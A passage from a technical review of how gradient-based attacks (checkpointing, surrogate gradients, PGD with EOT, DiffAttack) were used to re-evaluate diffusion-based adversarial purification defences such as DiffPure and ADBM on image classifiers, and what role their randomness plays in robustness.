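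Zhuang and colleagues describe the adjoint method as forgetting the forward path, and the mismatch between 0.257 and 0.240 is an example. But most of the error here arises because the backward run measures the slopes at the end of each step, whereas the forward run needs them at the start, where they are 0.1 and 0.240. Replacing 0.257 with the true value of 0.240 would raise the answer only to 0.91.

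The adjoint method also approximates the derivative of the continuous equation. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022), a thesis on neural networks built from such equations, distinguishes this from the derivative of the steps a computer takes. Over the same interval, the continuous equation $dx/dt = \tanh(4x) - x$ has a derivative of about 1.5, so even solving it exactly would not give the 3.08.

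A surrogate that covers the same interval in one step of $h$ = 1 ends at 0.380 instead of 0.492, but its derivative is about 3.42, only 11% too high. The error in the output doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the surrogate's gradient.

Such coarse steps exaggerate the adjoint error. With four steps of 0.25, the exact derivative is 2.23 and the adjoint estimate is 1.04, but with a hundred steps of 0.01 the two differ by less than 4%. DiffPure also takes a hundred steps, but the slope of a large neural network can change far more abruptly than that of tanh, so we can't infer the size of DiffPure's error from this example.

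All of these estimates are positive too, so PGD would move in the same direction with any of them. But an image has thousands of colour values that affect one another, so the gradient for each value is a sum of many positive and negative contributions. If the method shrinks some contributions more than others, the sum can change sign, and PGD would then move that value in the wrong direction.

### Why AutoAttack did worse than PGD

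Better gradients explain only part of the drop in DiffPure's robust accuracy from the published 70.64% to Lee and Kim's 46.84%. When Lee and Kim also used surrogate gradients with the version of AutoAttack for random defences, DiffPure's robust accuracy was still 63.60%. The next table compares their results with Nie and colleagues' original figure, which came from AutoAttack with adjoint gradients.

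| Attack on DiffPure | Adjoint gradient | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64% | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | 74.38% | 46.84% |

With AutoAttack, the better gradient lowered accuracy by seven points. Switching to PGD while keeping the adjoint gradient did not lower it. Making both changes lowered it by almost 24 points, so the gradient's effect depends on the attack. PGD ran for 200 rounds and AutoAttack for 100, which may explain some of PGD's advantage. But the gap between the two attacks also widened as Lee and Kim increased the noise in the purifier, which suggests that randomness was a cause.

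*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which was designed mainly for deterministic classifiers. Croce and Hein thought it could also test random defences, and adapted it by averaging each gradient over 20 runs. They left out FAB, one of its four attacks, because FAB stops right at the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can undo the attack. They tested nine combinations of random defence and perturbation limit, and accuracy was below the published figure in all nine, by more than ten points in seven.

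However, six of those nine cases were a weak test of randomness. They involved three versions of one model. Croce and Hein reported that its random component had little influence, and they built their attacks on it with the deterministic version of their package. A diffusion purifier depends far more on its randomness than that model did.

This can mislead AutoAttack in at least two ways. The first involves how APGD adjusts its step size. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent moves raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped improving. It then returns to the image that produced that highest loss. Against a random defence, the loss varies even when the image stays the same, so a lucky draw can give one image a higher loss than better images get later. APGD would then shrink its steps too early and return to the lucky image. Plain PGD avoids this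 because it keeps a fixed step size and doesn't use the loss value.

The second problem is AutoAttack's criterion for success. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traced the package's poor results to code that accepts an image as adversarial after a single misclassification. Suppose the defence misclassifies an altered image in three purifications out of ten. Over five separate checks, there is an 83% chance of at least one error, which is enough for AutoAttack to keep the image. When the tester purifies the image again for the final score, the defence has a 70% chance of classifying it correctly. Kang and colleagues also note that, in attacks on diffusion purifiers, one misclassification doesn't mean the image will usually be misclassified, and they recommend continuing to push it further from the decision boundary.

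Something similar can happen before the attack begins. Croce and colleagues pointed out that, by default, AutoAttack returns an image unchanged if the classifier already gets it wrong. DiffPure misclassifies about one in ten clean images, and some of those errors are due to random noise. An image misclassified for that reason is never attacked and may well be classified correctly the next time it is checked.

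*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* repaired AutoAttack by having it evaluate each candidate image 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. With exact gradients, DiffPure's accuracy then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the 55.96% under PGD with 20 rounds and ten runs per round. The accuracy of two other diffusion purifiers fell by ten or eleven points, to slightly below their PGD scores. The repair closed the gap with PGD without changing APGD's step-size rule, so accepting images that had succeeded by luck was probably the larger fault in those tests. The repaired package took nearly 25 hours on one of the purifiers, five times as long as PGD, so PGD remained the more practical attack.

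The choice of attack also affects the comparison with adversarial training. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) tested both kinds of defence with both attacks and found that adversarially trained classifiers did better under PGD with EOT, while purifiers did better under AutoAttack. The fairest comparison therefore uses each defence's lower score. At 46.84% accuracy, DiffPure goes from leading the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design by five points to trailing it by 18. RobustBench does not accept randomised defences.

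### Lee and Kim's recommendations and their own defence

Lee and Kim recommended PGD with EOT instead of AutoAttack for testing diffusion purifiers. They favoured computing the gradient by backpropagating through the whole defence when memory allows, as it does for ADP, which takes at most eight steps. Otherwise, they favoured backpropagating through a surrogate process. Later papers adopted this procedure, including *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, which used it to test its own defence.

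In Lee and Kim's ImageNet tests, attacks were stronger when the surrogate used the same number of purification rounds as the defence. They tested purifiers that cleaned each image either once or twice, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Against the single-round purifier, a single-round surrogate left 19.84% accuracy and a two-round surrogate left 26.84%. Against the two-round purifier, the single-round surrogate left 27.85% and the two-round surrogate left 25.00%. These attacks used only 20 rounds of PGD because ImageNet takes much more computation, so a longer attack might have lowered all four figures.

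The same study proposed a new purifier, gradual noise scheduling, which cleans the image several times and raises the noise in stages, from 30 to 50 to 125 diffusion steps. On CIFAR-10 it kept 55.82% accuracy under PGD with EOT, nine points more than DiffPure but still well below the best adversarially trained classifiers.

Lee and Kim attacked their own defence with six surrogates and reported the lowest result. The most effective surrogate took one denoising step at each of the two lower noise levels and five at the highest, seven in all. A surrogate with 20 steps, five in each of four rounds, was less effective and left robust accuracy at 56.80%. The least effective skipped the two lower noise levels and purified twice at the highest, which left robust accuracy at 62.73%. Had they tried only that surrogate, they would have overestimated the defence's robust accuracy by seven points.

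## Computing gradients through the whole chain on limited memory, 2023 to 2024

Lee and Kim differentiated a shortened chain because the full chain's graph, the record of internal values that software keeps for the backward pass, did not fit in memory. Checkpointing reduces the memory needed by saving only the images between steps and recomputing everything else during the backward pass. It gives the exact gradient of the full chain without a surrogate or a second differential equation. Engineers already used the technique to train very deep networks, and in 2023 two groups used it against DiffPure.

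### How checkpointing works

To compute one gradient, the attacker works through these steps:

1. Run the purifier forwards without recording a graph, and save the image after every step.
2. Classify the purified image $x_0$ and compute $g_0$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that image.
3. Load the saved image $x_1$, repeat the single step from $x_1$ to $x_0$ while recording its graph, and use that graph to turn $g_0$ into $g_1$, the gradient with respect to $x_1$.
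4. Delete the graph, load $x_2$, and continue in the same way up to the noisiest image.
5. Multiply the result by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}$ to account for the initial noising.

Each pass through the third step applies the chain rule once:

$$g_t = \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} g_{t-1} = \nabla_{x_t}\,\langle x_{t-1},\, g_{t-1}\rangle$$

The software uses the expression on the right. It multiplies the recomputed image by $g_{t-1}$ element by element, adds up the products, and differentiates the sum, treating $g_{t-1}$ as a constant.

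In the one-number example with two steps of 0.5, checkpointing would save the values 0.1 and 0.240. The backward pass would compute slopes of 1.39 at 0.240 and 2.21 at 0.1, then multiply them to get the exact derivative of 3.08. The adjoint method gave 0.85 because it had neither value.

The attacker does not need to reproduce DiffPure's noise for the backward pass, because it affects the derivative only through the images the attacker has saved. Guided purifiers such as GDMP are harder, because each denoising step also depends on a freshly noised copy of the input. If the attacker draws new noise for the backward pass, the result is the gradient of a different computation. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) therefore records all the noise during the forward pass and reuses it during the backward pass. This is one of several corrections it makes to earlier checkpointing code.

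Checkpointing pays off because an image takes up far less memory than the graph of the step that produced it. In tests by Kang and colleagues, going from five to 20 steps with ordinary backpropagation raised memory use from 14.5 GB to 38.8 GB for 16 CIFAR-10 images. That is about 100 MB per image for each step, while the image itself, with 3,072 colour values, takes about 12 KB. For one image and a 100-step chain, the approximate requirements are:

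| | Ordinary backpropagation | Checkpointing |
|---|---|---|
| Graph held at any one time | 10 GB (100 steps) | 100 MB (1 step) |
| Saved images | none needed separately | 1.2 MB |
| Forward runs of the network | 100 | 200 |
| Backward runs of the network | 100 | 100 |

Saving the intermediate images increases memory use only slightly as the chain grows. Kang and colleagues measured 2.9 GB for 16 images at 30 steps and 3.9 GB at 1,000 steps. The adjoint method avoids storing these intermediate images by reconstructing them. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, this saved about a megabyte per input image but made the gradient inexact.

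Checkpointing requires a second forward run. If a backward run takes about twice as long as a forward one, this increases the total time by a third. Kang and colleagues measured a smaller increase, from 1.80 seconds without checkpointing to 1.82 with it for 20 steps. Computing time remains the main obstacle. At the speed they measured, one gradient through 100 steps would take about nine seconds for 16 images. An attack on 512 images with 200 rounds of PGD and 20 runs per round would take almost two weeks on their graphics card.

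### DiffAttack and its extra loss

Kang and colleagues presented DiffAttack at NeurIPS in 2023. It computes all its gradients with checkpointing, which they call segment-wise forwarding-backwarding, and adds a new loss. The adjoint method appears in the paper only as part of the baseline, the attack Nie and colleagues had used.

The new loss was meant to deal with gradients that vanish or explode as they pass back from the classifier. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth at each step falls to less than 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by a tenth at each step reaches almost 14,000 times its original size. The gradient of a loss applied partway along the chain passes through fewer steps to reach the pixels. But an ordinary classifier cannot be used to compute such a loss, because it was trained on clean images and the intermediate images are noisy. Training a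 separate classifier for each noise level would take too much computation.

Kang and colleagues instead compared the images on the way up with those on the way down. Let $x_t$ be the image at noise level $t$ while the purifier is adding noise, and $x'_t$ the image at the same level while it is removing noise. The deviated-reconstruction loss is their average distance over a sample of noise levels, with weights $w(t)$:

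$$L_{dev} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\,w(t)\;\mathbb{E}\,d(x_t, x'_t)\right]$$

The attack maximises $L_{cls} + \lambda L_{dev}$, where $L_{cls}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ is 1. The $L_{dev}$ term pushes the denoising path away from the noising path, which is meant to make the purifier produce a wrong image that the classifier mislabels.

They supported this with a theorem. Let $q_t$ and $q'_t$ be the distributions of $x_t$ and $x'_t$ for an attacked image with perturbation $\delta$. The total variation distance between them, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones, satisfies

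$$D_{TV}(q_t, q'_t) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s_\theta - \nabla\log q'_t\|^2 + C_1} + \sqrt{2 - 2e^{-C_2\|\delta\|^2}} + \epsilon_{re}$$

The first term contains the error of the score network, $\epsilon_{re}$ is the model's reconstruction error on clean images, and $C_2$ equals $1/(8(1-\bar\alpha_t))$. Kang and colleagues reason that increasing the distance between the two distributions must increase the score error, but this follows only if the other terms are small. With DiffPure's settings and a perturbation at the full 8/255 limit, the middle term alone is about 1.41. The distance cannot exceed 1, so the inequality holds however accurate the score network is. The case for the extra loss therefore depends on the experiments.

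DiffAttack ran for 100 rounds with 20 purifications per round. The table compares it with the strongest earlier attack on each system. The discrete purifier denoises in numbered steps, as the original diffusion models do. The adjoint method does not apply to these steps, so the earlier result for this purifier comes from BPDA.

| System | Limit | Earlier attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
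| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 4/255 | 82.81% | 71.88% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255 | 71.29% | 45.31% |
| Discrete purifier, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 75.00% | 54.69% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4/255 | 43.18% | 32.81% |

These are the original figures; Du and colleagues re-scored the attack in 2026. On ImageNet, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 went from three points ahead of adversarial training to almost ten points behind. Query attacks on the CIFAR-10 system with the smaller classifier had left accuracy above 82%.

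It is hard to tell from these results how much of the drop came from using exact gradients, because DiffAttack also added the extra loss and kept working on images that the system had already misclassified. Kang and colleagues varied the weight of the extra loss, $\lambda$, but did not report a run without it. DiffPure's accuracy was 54.69% with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 46.88% at 1 and 53.12% at 10. Even with $\lambda$ at 0.1, a tenth of its usual value, the attack lowered accuracy 16 points further than the adjoint attack did.

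The eight-point benefit of the best $\lambda$ is less certain than it looks. All three figures are multiples of 1/64, and so are all nine of DiffAttack's results against DiffPure on the two datasets. The paper describes averaging three runs on 512 images, which would very rarely produce only such multiples. If the figures come from only 64 images, each has a standard error of about six points.

A further experiment tested where along the chain to apply the extra loss. Spreading the loss terms evenly over the noise levels worked better than concentrating the same number in the first or last third. The paper gives two incompatible explanations. According to its description of the method, the loss relieves the gradient problem at high noise levels, where the route back to the pixels is short. According to its discussion of this experiment, gradients behave well at low noise levels and badly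 at high ones. The first explanation fits the order in which the purifier runs.

Robust accuracy also depended on the length of the chain. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it rose under DiffAttack from 12.46% at 50 diffusion steps to 28.13% at 150, then fell to 26.83% at 200. Accuracy on clean images fell throughout, from 71.88% at 50 steps to 65.62% at 200. Some designers of discrete purifiers had preferred short chains, which preserve the image better, and these results suggest that such purifiers were especially easy to attack.

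### Exact gradients with an ordinary loss

The second group to use checkpointing in 2023 kept the standard attack. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared DiffPure with their own defence, which uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. They judged the adjoint method too weak for a fair comparison, so they ran PGD with checkpointed gradients, ten runs per round and steps of 1/255. With 80 rounds, DiffPure's accuracy on 512 images fell from the published 71.29% to 53.52%. In the final version of the paper, from 2024, it fell to 44.53% with 200 rounds.

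DiffPure's gradients are so random that ten runs seem very few for estimating the gradient in any single round. Chen and colleagues computed the gradient ten times for each of 100 images and measured how closely the directions agreed. By this measure, the attacker would have to average more than 640 runs to make DiffPure's gradient as consistent as a single gradient of their own classifier. But PGD also averages over rounds, because every round draws new noise and moves the image only a little, so 200 rounds of ten runs use 2,000 different draws.

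*ADBM* (2024) examined how much averaging is enough. It criticises the surrogate attack for not using the full gradient and the 80-round attack for using too few rounds or runs. (Huanran Chen, first author of the paper with the 80-round attack, also worked on *ADBM*.) *ADBM*'s own test used checkpointed gradients with 200 rounds of PGD and 20 runs per round, repeated three times on 512 images. It then doubled the runs and, separately, the rounds.

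The following table brings together the results for DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255.

| Source | Gradient | Rounds | Runs per round | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint, AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | 51.13% |
| Chen and colleagues, first test | Exact | 80 | 10 | 53.52% |
| Chen and colleagues, final test | Exact | 200 | 10 | 44.53% |
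| Kang and colleagues | Exact, extra loss | 100 | 20 | 45.31% |
| *ADBM* | Exact | 200 | 20 | 45.83% |
| *ADBM* | Exact | 200 | 40 | 45.64% |
| *ADBM* | Exact | 400 | 20 | 46.16% |

The five lowest results are within two points of one another, although they come from three different attacks. Doubling the runs or the rounds made no measurable difference. So PGD had reached its limit on this defence at around 45%, at least when the tester purifies each finished image once.

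With this classifier and the same number of rounds and runs, switching from the surrogate to the exact gradient lowered accuracy by about five points. Lee and Kim's better-known figure of 46.84% is for the smaller WideResNet-28-10, so comparing it with *ADBM*'s 45.83% understates the effect of the switch. Even so, the surrogate had already caused most of the drop from 71.29%.

The extra loss in DiffAttack appears to have been unnecessary. Plain PGD did as well without it, and Kassis and colleagues later concluded that the loss hinders the attack. Vanishing gradients may not have been a serious obstacle, since a gradient that shrinks evenly across the image keeps the signs that PGD uses.

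### Does a longer chain protect?

*ADBM* tested the vanishing-gradient idea more directly by changing the number of denoising steps. It kept the initial noise the same and compared random denoising with a deterministic sampler that adds no further noise.

| Denoising steps | Robust accuracy, random | Robust accuracy, deterministic | Clean accuracy, random | Clean accuracy, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
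| 100 | 45.83% | 41.21% | 90.49% | 93.50% |
| 10 | 41.02% | 41.02% | 84.77% | 92.18% |
| 5 | 31.25% | 42.16% | 68.75% | 92.38% |
| 1 | not reported | 41.41% | 17.58% | 91.80% |

With the deterministic sampler, one step was as robust as 100, though the attack took far longer with 100. If gradients faded along the chain, the attack should have done worse against 100 steps. Random denoising did need many steps to be robust, but with few steps it also lost accuracy on clean images, so much of its drop in robustness came from poorer images.

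The top row also helps explain the 31-point gap that Nie and colleagues found between random and deterministic denoising. With exact gradients and PGD, the gap is less than five points. The deterministic figure is almost the same as in 2022, while the random one is about 25 points lower. The classifiers differ, but Nie and colleagues found almost identical robustness with both. Most of the apparent benefit of random denoising in 2022 therefore came from a weak attack on it.

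Revealing this required a suitable attack as well as exact gradients. When *ADBM* gave AutoAttack exact gradients against DiffPure with five deterministic steps, accuracy was 62.70%, compared with 42.2% under PGD. Two older attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation were also weaker than PGD. With the ℓ2 limit, accuracy was 74.8% and 78.3% after 1,000 rounds of these attacks, compared with 60.8% after 200 rounds of PGD.

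*ADBM*'s AutoAttack result is hard to reconcile with the 39.86% that Nie and colleagues obtained with the same package on the deterministic version of their defence. They ran two versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower score, whereas *ADBM* used only the version for random defences, which may explain part of the difference.

### What gets through the purifier

Once exact gradients were available, researchers could ask which part of the system was failing. Kang and colleagues attributed the failure to the diffusion model. They took DiffAttack's success as evidence that the score network gives the wrong direction for some noisy images, and suggested training a more robust score network.

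Chen and colleagues mostly blamed the classifier. In their attacks, the diffusion model never produced an image of a different class, but some of the perturbation survived purification, and the classifier was sensitive to what remained. In 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they suppressed or redirected a perturbation more often than they restored the original image, which is compatible with Chen and colleagues' view.

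Results with different classifiers support this second explanation. *ADBM* tested the same five-step DiffPure in front of two convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Robust accuracy was about 42% with either convolutional network but 25.0% with the transformer. If the purifier were turning pictures into other objects, changing the classifier should affect robust accuracy much less.

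But the perturbations that survived purification also misled classifiers that the attacker had not used. Kang and colleagues built attack images against DiffPure with a ResNet-50, which reduced accuracy to 28.13%, and then swapped in other classifiers. Accuracy was 37.28% with a WideResNet-50-2 and 39.62% with DeiT-S, a vision transformer.

### A purifier trained on attacked images

*ADBM* also proposed a new purifier, the adversarial diffusion bridge model. DiffPure's diffusion model was trained only on clean images, and attacked images still differ from clean ones at the noise levels DiffPure can use. The new purifier learns to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

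Ordinary diffusion training asks the network to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ in an image. Here the training image also contains part of an adversarial perturbation $\epsilon_a$, and the network has to estimate a weighted sum of the two:

$$L_b = \mathbb{E}\left\|\,c_t\,\epsilon_a + \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x^d_t, t)\right\|^2, \qquad c_t = \frac{\bar\alpha_T}{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

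At $T$, the noise level where purification starts, the training image $x^d_t$ contains the whole perturbation, as an attacked image would. The share of the perturbation in the image then falls with the noise level and reaches zero at the clean image. A network that learns to denoise these images subtracts the perturbation along with the noise, so the purifier can run exactly as before.

The perturbations come from a three-round PGD attack on the purifier and a fixed classifier together. To avoid averaging over many runs, training draws the noise and the noise level once and holds both fixed while building the perturbation and updating the network. Redrawing either, or leaving out the classifier, lowered the trained purifier's robust accuracy from 47.7% to about 44%. Training starts from an existing diffusion model and takes about a tenth as many steps as that model's original training.

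A theorem in the paper shows that, for a purifier with one deterministic step, the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most a constant times the training loss. If the loss were zero, the purifier would remove every perturbation. But the bound is small only if the loss is low on the image the attacker submits, and an attacker can search for perturbations that make it high.

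*ADBM* tested its purifier with the same attack it had used on DiffPure, which used exact gradients, 200 rounds and 20 runs per round. Both purifiers used five deterministic steps. On CIFAR-10, the new purifier kept 47.7% accuracy and DiffPure kept 42.2%, with a spread of about two points between runs for each. The advantage was larger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (47.9% to 39.7%), and smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (25.2% to 22.2%). Because the new purifier did better on all three datasets, its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

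However, five-step DiffPure is a weaker baseline than the original. With 100 random steps, DiffPure had kept 45.83%, so the new purifier leads it by only about two points. The practical gain is mostly speed, since purifying and classifying a CIFAR-10 image takes a quarter of a second with five steps and 4.4 seconds with 100.

Neither purifier came close to adversarially trained classifiers on the type of attack those classifiers were trained against. The best trained classifier kept 70.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. When the limit applied to the sum of all the changes (the ℓ1 distance), it kept only 8.48%, while the new purifier kept 49.6%. Exact gradients therefore did less damage to the original argument for purification, that it does not depend on knowing the attack in advance, than to DiffPure's lead on the standard benchmark. GDMP did worse than DiffPure in the same ℓ∞ test,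 keeping 22.07%, so guiding the image back towards the input had apparently helped the attacker.

Attackers without the weights had far less success. DiffPure kept above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three query attacks, less than three points below its accuracy on clean images, but only 42.2% against an attacker with exact gradients. The new purifier's accuracy under the query attacks was similar to DiffPure's. *ADBM* counts this robustness to query attacks as an advantage in realistic settings, where attackers often can only submit images and see the outputs.

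## The case that randomness itself protects, 2024 to 2025

Exact gradients and long attacks brought DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to about 45%, whereas similar attacks reduce an unprotected classifier's accuracy to zero. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, presented at ICLR in 2025, Yiming Liu, Kezhao Liu and colleagues tried to explain the remaining accuracy. They argue that purifiers are poor at removing perturbations, and that some accuracy survives because an attacker who cannot predict the purifier's random numbers cannot find the most damaging perturbation.

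The usual explanation for diffusion purification's robustness relies on Nie and colleagues' theorem about added noise, but that theorem did not show how much of the measured robustness came from the noise.

Liu and colleagues treat the purifier and classifier together as a function $f(x,\xi)$ of the image $x$ and the random numbers $\xi$. An ordinary white-box attacker knows $f$ but not $\xi$, so they consider the standard test an incomplete white-box test.

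If the purifier removed perturbations well, it would do so for almost any $\xi$, and revealing $\xi$ to the attacker should make little difference. In their experiments, it makes a large difference. They conclude that the random numbers protect the system by hiding the most damaging direction. Adversarial training instead makes the loss rise slowly in every direction.

### Telling the attacker the random numbers

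Liu and colleagues' deterministic white-box test fixes the random numbers that the defence will use for the final score and gives them to the attacker. The purifier is then deterministic, so PGD can attack it without EOT. They suggest this could happen in practice if an attacker learned the seed of the random number generator.

They tested two purifiers that follow DiffPure's recipe with a smaller diffusion network. The DDPM version (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) denoises randomly, as DiffPure does. The DDIM version (denoising diffusion implicit models) denoises deterministically, so only its initial noise is random. The attacks used exact gradients, 20 rounds of PGD and a limit of 8/255 on the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images. When the noise was secret, the attacker averaged ten runs per round.

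| Random numbers the attacker knows | Robust accuracy, DDPM |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Initial noise | 45.41% |
| Denoising noise | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Revealing the initial noise to the attacker lowered the DDPM version's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The DDIM version had 42.19% accuracy when its noise was secret, but lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew the initial noise. If that noise protected images mainly by obscuring adversarial perturbations, revealing it should have affected both versions similarly. The DDPM version still had secret noise in its denoising steps, while the DDIM version had no secret noise left.

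Each source of noise also makes up for some of the protection lost when the other is revealed. Revealing them separately lowered the DDPM version's score by 1.9 and 12.0 points, but revealing both lowered it by 30.5.

The remaining 16.80% shows that the purifier does remove something, because the same classifier scored zero without it. This figure is an upper bound, since a longer attack with known noise might lower it further.

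Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, independently used the same test and got similar results. With fixed, known noise, they measured 23.7% robust accuracy for DDPM and 10.9% for DDIM. On ImageNet, fixing the noise of a guided purifier lowered its accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%, even though the attack used only BPDA.

They also examined how a purifier protects when its noise is known. They took many slightly altered copies of an image, whose average distance from their centre was 1.00, and purified them all with the same random numbers. This shrank the average distance to 0.24. When each copy received different random numbers, the distance grew to 3.28.

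A smaller perturbation is less likely to push the image across the classifier's decision boundary, so stronger shrinking should increase robustness. The DDPM results fit this. With 50 diffusion steps of noise, the purifier shrank small random changes to 30% of their size, and accuracy with known noise was 8.6%. With 150 steps, it shrank them to 20%, and accuracy was 35.3%.

The same measurements are evidence against the idea that purification restores the original image. DDPM purification increased the ℓ2 distance between attacked images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. It moves nearby images closer to one another, but where they end up depends mostly on the random numbers used.

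### Sampling error and the true gap

An attacker who doesn't know the noise has two difficulties. The first is sampling error, which EOT reduces by averaging more runs. The second is that the average direction differs from the best direction for the noise the defence actually draws, and averaging more runs doesn't reduce that difference.

The gradient for a single colour value can illustrate both. Suppose that it varies from run to run with a roughly normal distribution, and that its mean is a tenth of its standard deviation. PGD needs only the sign. If the attacker averages $n$ runs, the chance of getting the sign of the mean right is

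$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{10}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 54% with one run, 62% with ten and 87% with 128. Sampling error therefore fades, though slowly.

Even an attacker who knows the mean exactly doesn't know which single draw of noise the defence will use to purify the final image. The gradient for that draw has the same sign as the mean only 54% of the time, while an attacker who knew the draw would choose the right sign every time. If every colour value behaved like this one, then to a first approximation the attacker with the exact mean would raise the loss by only about an eighth as much as the attacker who knew the draw.

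The general relationship is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,L(f(x+\delta,\xi),y)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\ \max_{\delta}\,L(f(x+\delta,\xi),y)$$

On the left, the attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ before the defence draws its noise. On the right, the attacker sees the noise first and can choose a different perturbation for each draw. The left side is never larger than the right, and the difference between them is the true gap.

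The results with secret noise show how much sampling error can matter. All the attacks in this table used exact gradients.

| Purifier | 20 rounds, 1 run per round | 20 rounds, 10 runs | 200 rounds, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 69.04% | 55.96% | 48.93% |
| DDPM | 60.25% | 47.27% | 41.02% |
| GDMP | 53.13% | 40.97% | not reported |

Averaging ten runs instead of one lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 13 points. The strongest attack, which used more rounds as well as more runs, lowered it by another seven, so averaging alone doesn't explain that further drop. *ADBM* had found that going from 20 runs to 40 made no measurable difference in an attack of 200 rounds. Sampling error therefore explains much of DiffPure's apparent strength against short attacks, but probably little of the strength that remains after long ones.

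In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (NeurIPS 2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues re-tested five earlier random defences that other researchers had broken with EOT. They ran each defence only once per round of PGD and adjusted the number of rounds and the step size. The attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images, so averaging over PGD's rounds was enough to overcome the randomness. EOT helped only against defences with much more randomness. DiffPure keeps about half its accuracy against attacks that use 4,000 runs per image, so it is far more resistant than those five.

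The DDPM purifier gives the best estimate of the true gap. It kept 41.02% accuracy under the strongest attack with secret noise and 16.80% when the attacker knew the noise, a difference of about 24 points. The estimate is rough because the attack with known noise ran for only 20 rounds, and a better attack could lower either figure.

Liu and colleagues also tried to isolate the true gap by limiting the purifier to 128 sets of random numbers and giving the attacker all of them, so that the gradient could be averaged over every set with no sampling error. They took one step in that gradient's direction, enlarged the perturbation by up to 16 times and measured the loss. The loss rose much less than when they targeted a single known set.

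They took this as evidence that no single direction works well against every draw. But the experiment used only 128 images, measured loss rather than accuracy, and followed a straight line from a single gradient step. A longer search might find a perturbation that works against most of the 128 sets, even if the first averaged gradient does not point towards it.

Yuezhang and Wei compared the directions of the final perturbations. Two perturbations made for different fixed draws had a correlation of only 0.08. An EOT perturbation, which averages over random draws, had a correlation of 0.17 with one made for a known draw, so it was better aligned but still pointed in a very different direction. Some of that difference may be sampling error, because Yuezhang and Wei expect an attack with many more runs to align better and do more damage.

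They use a geometric model to explain why alignment matters. They suggest that, around most images, the perturbations that fool the classifier form a cap centred on the most damaging direction. A perturbation works if it points far enough towards the centre of the cap, and its other components hardly matter. To test this on an undefended classifier, they gradually rotated perturbations from random directions towards the adversarial one, and accuracy fell abruptly during the rotation for most of 1,000 images. In a purifier, each draw of noise would have its own cap, so a perturbation aimed at the average could miss many of them.

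### Does more randomness help?

If secret noise protects, adding more of it might help. Liu and colleagues added a second source of noise, called a corrector, to DiffPure's denoising, and accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack rose from 55.96% to 59.77%. Clean accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%, and accuracy under an ℓ2 attack fell slightly. They used the shorter attack, with 20 rounds and ten runs, so some of the four-point gain could be sampling error that a longer attack would remove.

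An earlier study found that the best amount was slightly less than the standard one. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, added a setting $\lambda$ to the denoising equation:

$$dx = \left[f(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\lambda^2\right)g(t)^2\,s(x,t)\right]dt + \lambda\,g(t)\,d\bar w$$

Here $f$ and $g$ describe how the forward process adds noise, and $s$ is the score. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 makes denoising deterministic, and setting it to 1 gives the standard random version. With an exact score, the distribution of images at each noise level is the same for every $\lambda$.

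On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that is much easier than CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 90.51% with $\lambda$ at 0, 93.36% at 0.75 and 92.98% at 1. These differ by less than three points. *ADBM* found a similarly modest gap on CIFAR-10, of less than five points, between random and deterministic denoising. Deterministic denoising still leaves the initial noise secret, however, so neither comparison measures the total effect of randomness.

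### Training the purifier to remove more

If purifiers remove perturbations poorly, training them to do it better should add protection that doesn't depend on secrecy. Liu and colleagues developed adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT) to do this. Like *ADBM*, ADDT further trains an existing diffusion model on images with adversarial perturbations.

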